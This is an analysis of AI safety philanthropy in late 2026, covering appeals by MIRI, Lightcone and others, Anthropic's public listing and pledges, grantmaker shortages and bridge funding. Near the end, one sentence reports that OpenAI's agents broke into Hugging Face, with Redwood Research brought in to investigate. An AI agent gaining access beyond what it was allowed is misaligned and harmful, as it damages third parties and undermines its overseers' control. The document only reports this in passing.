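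Donors can also check some plans once the year is over. MIRI split its projected 2026 budget into about $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which donors will be able to compare with what it spends. They can confirm a match too, because SFF publishes how much of each recommendation is an ordinary grant and how much is a match. SFF describes its matching pledges as non-binding but expects to honour them.

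Other claims depend on private intentions. Outsiders can't verify that Lightcone would close if it raised less than $1.4 million unless that happens, and even then its leaders could change their minds. Outsiders also can't see an organisation's conversations with rich donors, or know what a foundation would have paid if the public had given nothing. Until the organisation hires an extra employee, they can't check how much good that person would do.

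An organisation can present its needs strategically and still tell the truth. Lightcone, for example, left its survival threshold off the progress bar but stated it in the text. A donor who suspects that an organisation has chosen its most alarming true number can ask for other figures, including its cash, monthly spending and pending grant applications. Green-Lowe published all of these for the Center for AI Policy.

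## Is the money missing, or only late?

Donors now have much more money to give away than when MIRI and Lightcone published their appeals in December 2025. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge is worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about 9,000 times the $12.3 million that MIRI, Lightcone, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for in late 2025.

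If a small part of this wealth reaches AI safety nonprofits, many of their funding gaps could close within a year or two. Donors would then mainly need to keep good organisations going until the money arrives. But some groups may never receive any of it.

### What the listing has released so far

Very little of the money is available yet.

| Source | Value at the listing price | What could delay or divert it |
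|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders choose when and where to give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Needs stockholders' approval, and has no settled list of causes |
| Other employees' shares | Unknown | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund would be a company that Anthropic owns, which gives it more freedom than a charity. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the main company, and it won't use the fund's shares for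 lobbying or political giving. So AI safety nonprofits may get some of this money, but they aren't its obvious recipients, and a lobbying group like the Center for AI Policy could not use it for its main work.

Anthropic's employees are a more likely source of grants for small groups. The company has about 5,300 employees, and when they give shares to charity, it adds shares of its own. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), it added three shares for every one that early hires gave, and about half of the staff take part in donation matching. An early employee who gave $1 million could therefore direct $4 million.

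Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, close to the $40 billion that Coefficient's chief executive expects. Both estimates cover all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If 5% of Ransohoff's figure did, that would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected the field's main funders to give in 2026.

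### The case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and usually gives away half of his income, argued in December 2025 that donors should give more before Anthropic's employees were able to donate. He was considering using some of his savings to give more himself.

In his example, other donors will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives half each year, it gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 he could give in either year would add 9% to the charity's income this year but only 1% next year.

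Kaufman also thought that organisations need time to grow, so early gifts are most useful when they help a group prepare to spend larger sums well. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

The size of the advantage depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If every 1% added to a year's income does the same amount of good, Kaufman's $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next. With the slower decline assumed earlier for an ordinary group, where s is 0.2, it does only about one and a half times as much.

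He doesn't need to be confident that the new money will come. If it never comes and other donors give $1 million again, he would have done only slightly better by splitting his gift. On the first assumption, giving everything now is better as long as the chance of the tenfold increase is above roughly 10%. This calculation leaves out anything he might learn about the charity by waiting.

Readers raised several objections:

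- Young companies that grow fast without making a profit often fail, and people had already relied too heavily on money from FTX.
- Many people become less generous once they are rich. One reader knew of surprisingly few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall.
- Large funders can see the new money coming too. They should already have moved their own spending forward, until an extra dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next.
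- The new donors may not like the same charities. One reader expected the listing to help research on how AI models work internally, but probably not PauseAI.

Together, the last two objections narrow the argument a lot. If Coefficient already funds an organisation, it can smooth that organisation's income itself. If neither Coefficient nor Anthropic's employees would ever fund it, next year's $10 million won't come, and there is no special reason to hurry. Kaufman's argument is strongest for organisations that today's large funders leave out but the new donors would support. Lightcone might be one, since many people who work on AI use LessWrong.

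The charity also has to be short of money now. MIRI already had enough for 15 months when it appealed in December 2025, and the two large gifts arrived within weeks, so a donor who hurried to give to MIRI probably didn't speed up its work by much.

#### How the forecasts turned out

When Kaufman wrote, users of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, expected Anthropic to go public around June 2027. Lightcone's appeal that month put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 35%, roughly consistent with that date. Anthropic went public about seven months before the Manifold date, at five times the $300 billion valuation that Kaufman used. One event can't show whether 35% was too low, but donors who dismissed a public listing as far off were wrong.

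Lightcone also expected that by the end of 2026 people would be looking to give away more than $5 billion a year. This forecast is harder to score because it concerns how much people want to give, which can rise steeply while recipients' bank balances stay the same. If the founders gave away 5% of their pledged shares each year, that alone would be $5.6 billion, so the wealth and the stated intention exist, but most of the gifts haven't been made.

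AI safety funding grew in 2026, mostly without money from the Anthropic employees. The Bulletin's estimates for the main funders add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, a little more than triple. If Kaufman's charity had grown at that rate, his $100,000 would have added 9% to its income in 2025 and 3% in 2026. Giving early would still have been better, but by much less than in his example.

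### Too little money, or too few people to read proposals?

A group can go without funding in a well-funded field because nobody has time to assess it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety. By the Bulletin's totals, each was responsible for an average of $9–18 million in 2025 and, if their number hasn't changed, $30–59 million in 2026.

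A hypothetical fund shows why more money may not help. It has three grantmakers, who each assess 60 proposals a year and approve a third of them, for an average of $250,000 each. The fund therefore pays out $15 million a year. If its donor raises the budget from $20 million to $100 million, it still pays out $15 million, unless the grantmakers make larger grants or check proposals less carefully. Hiring a fourth grantmaker would add $5 million a year.

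Coefficient's experience has been similar. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar as before, which suggests it had been missing good proposals because it had too few staff.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, for the same reason, much of the new money might take years to deploy. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient and wrote the piece to interest people in grantmaking jobs, but Coefficient's numbers support the warning.

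There may also be too few projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the team back. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving has since begun to look for founders. Through *Project Tailwind*, it invited them in September 2026 to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, in the same season that existing groups were asking the public for money. Coefficient evidently wants some kinds of work that those groups don't do.

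Earlier cases include shortages of both money and grantmakers' time. Apart Research said the fund that rejected it was itself short of money. If Habryka is right, Lightcone needed someone at Open Philanthropy with time to look at its other projects.

Public donors can help in both situations, because someone who gives to a group that nobody has assessed supplies judgement as well as cash. But most donors have less time than a professional, and many rely on published guides, which also depend on a few busy people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has published a long yearly guide to nonprofits, didn't have time to update it for the 2026 giving season. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) instead offers his current outlook and some top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons.

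#### Can Lightcone Commons fill the gap?

Lightcone Commons, which has now decided its first round of grants, tries to make better use of existing evaluators by letting several funders share them and the applications they review. It also draws applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and its evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. That could help groups that lack funding only because they haven't asked the right people.

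Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders let them direct, so someone who directs $1 million gets $20,000. A $20 million round would pay at most $400,000 to all its evaluators combined. Lightcone Commons admits that this doesn't quite match industry salaries, though it is more than nearly anyone else in the nonprofit world pays.

When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $9 million and another $1 million, and both want a $200,000 project, they pay $180,000 and $20,000. This would settle part of the standoff between the hypothetical foundations North and South, because they would no longer have to argue about shares. Each would still have some reason to hide its interest, because a funder that doesn't want a project pays nothing towards it, and funders can see how others would distribute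 their money before committing any of their own.

Funders can leave at any time and promise nothing in advance, so applicants can't plan on the size of the next round.

Moving money faster brings other risks. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) compared the mood of November 2026 with that of 2022, when FTX's charitable fund gave many individuals budgets to hand out. He had heard that some people began performing for friends who controlled such budgets, and he wanted stronger reporting of conflicts of interest and money for investigating the funders. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major mistakes of 2022 were the good grants that nobody made. If Chen is right, every extra check risks more missed grants, because it takes up the time of the same few evaluators.

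### Who would still be left out?

The groups that want to stop or slow the AI companies have the most reason to doubt that the new money is meant for them. If they halved Anthropic's value, they would also halve the founders' pledges, from $112 billion to $56 billion. A sincere donor might still fund such a campaign, but that is a lot to expect of people who have spent years building the company. Critics of Anthropic fear that its staff will mostly fund technical research and ignore campaigns against the industry.

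Some of the critics would refuse the money anyway. Humans in Control, for example, does not accept gifts from founders and senior executives, which excludes the largest of the new fortunes.

Tallinn and Moskovitz are counterexamples. Both invested early in Anthropic and have still given money to groups that want to slow the industry down. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit. That removes a personal motive to protect the company, although their giving may still depend on its share price. But Tallinn and Moskovitz had funded AI safety for years before Anthropic listed, and its employees may behave differently.

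Work that takes a long time to assess is also at a disadvantage. A newly rich engineer can probably judge a research proposal in their own field, but may lack the contacts and experience to judge a lobbying group or a forum, whose results are also harder to measure. Such a donor can put shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the tax benefit straight away, and the law sets no date by which the money must reach a working charity. Adam Nash, who runs a company that offers these accounts, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did, but he has a commercial interest in their giving.

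Newer funders already cover some of the areas that get little funding. In the autumn of 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and Astralis promised a decision within eight weeks. Most grants were planned to be between $100,000 and $2 million, so a two-person team that needs $25,000 for a pilot would have to seek funding elsewhere.

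### What if AI share prices fall?

Several of the field's funders own shares in the same few companies. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI. How much Anthropic's founders, its employees and its planned fund can give depends on Anthropic's valuation, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. A group with grants from four of these sources may look secure and still lose most of its income in one bad month for AI companies.

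Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and cited Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) account for about 72% of the giving the Bulletin expects for 2026. If all three halved their AI safety grants after a crash, the field would lose roughly $640 million a year, more than all the funders in the Bulletin's table gave in 2025. It would still have about $1.1 billion, or twice the 2025 total. How much these funders would cut depends on what else they own and how much they have already sold.

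An 80% fall in Anthropic's valuation would bring it back to $300 billion, the figure that led Kaufman to expect billions in new donations. The founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion. A crash would therefore probably not end AI philanthropy, but it would hurt anyone who had hired staff expecting more money. The Center for AI Policy and Apart Research both got into trouble that way when their income fell in 2025. A fall before spring would also reduce the value of Anthropic employees' shares before most of them could sell.

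One person who answered Chen suggested that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in that world. If AI companies collapse because progress has stalled, there is more time to solve the problems. But share prices can fall for other reasons. Chen gave the example of a government shutting Anthropic down in favour of another developer's AI. The danger might then be as close as ever, and the money to deal with it would be gone.

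Outside watchdogs' independence is also at risk. Stan pointed out that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A Coefficient grant funds Redwood, so outsiders who investigate an AI company may themselves depend on the price of AI shares.

This is a better argument for large reserves than most that organisations give. Twelve months of spending may be enough when one funder drops out and others can step in, but it may not be when they all cut back together. A two-year rule like MIRI's therefore looks less extravagant, provided the savings aren't in AI shares. Lightcone's limit on donations from AI company staff offers less protection than it seems to, because much of its other support has come through SFF.

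### Are the appeals of late 2026 asking for a bridge?

Bridging money keeps an organisation going until income it can reasonably expect arrives. The new appeals can be read as requests for bridging money because the wealth exists, many of its owners say they want to give it away, and most of the employees among them have to wait until spring to do so. An organisation that closes before then won't be able to apply for that money.

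Coefficient Giving is already providing bridge funding in global health and wellbeing. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes its larger spending there as a "temporary surge". Coefficient wants to smooth funding over time and build up other grantmakers before the new donors arrive. It plans at least ten grants of $200,000 to $10 million to new funds, and at least three larger ones. It will consider whether each fund could attract $100 million or more from others. If the largest funder in AI safety thinks early funding is worthwhile in global health, a small donor can reasonably think the same about a forum or a research group.

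If employees can give from about April 2027, the wait after a December appeal is four months plus the time a decision takes. A fast decision, like Astralis's, takes eight weeks, while Lightcone Commons puts the average charitable application at six months or more. An organisation with no savings would therefore need to cover roughly six to ten months of costs. At the monthly costs in their last appeals, that comes to $1–1.7 million for Lightcone and $0.5–0.8 million for Apart. MIRI wouldn't need bridge funding, since it should still have about two years of spending in reserve.

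The opposing view is that a request for "bridge" funding is an ordinary request with a more appealing label. Donors heard in December 2025 that large sums were about a year away, and in December 2026 most of the employees' money is still some months away. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Bridge funding that was meant to last until summer may need extending, and a second donor would then be given the same argument.

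Many organisations also ask for more than they need to keep going. Balsa Research, the small policy group that Mowshowitz supports, works mainly on American shipping law, but its appeal of 1 December 2026 is a clear example. It typically raises about $100,000 a year. In 2025 it raised $280,000 and hired a full-time analyst. It now needs $250,000 to carry on much as it is, with a part-time editor added, and hopes for $650,000, which would pay for about three more positions. One good year has more than doubled the amount it needs to maintain its work. If AI safety groups use bridging money to grow, they will need even more from the new donors when that money runs out.

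A donor can test the claim by asking an organisation which future funders it has in mind, when they could pay, and why they would want to. Lightcone has a plausible answer because many of the people with new money already use its website, although its own limit prevents it from relying on them for everything. A technical research group probably has a better answer.

The question is much harder for PauseAI. It expected its money to run out in October 2026, a month before Anthropic listed, and it campaigns to halt the work that made Anthropic's shares valuable. Grassroots groups say they need money within weeks, but even a donor who can wait until summer has little reason to expect Anthropic's staff to take over the funding. A gift to PauseAI this winter is ordinary support and may need repeating next year.
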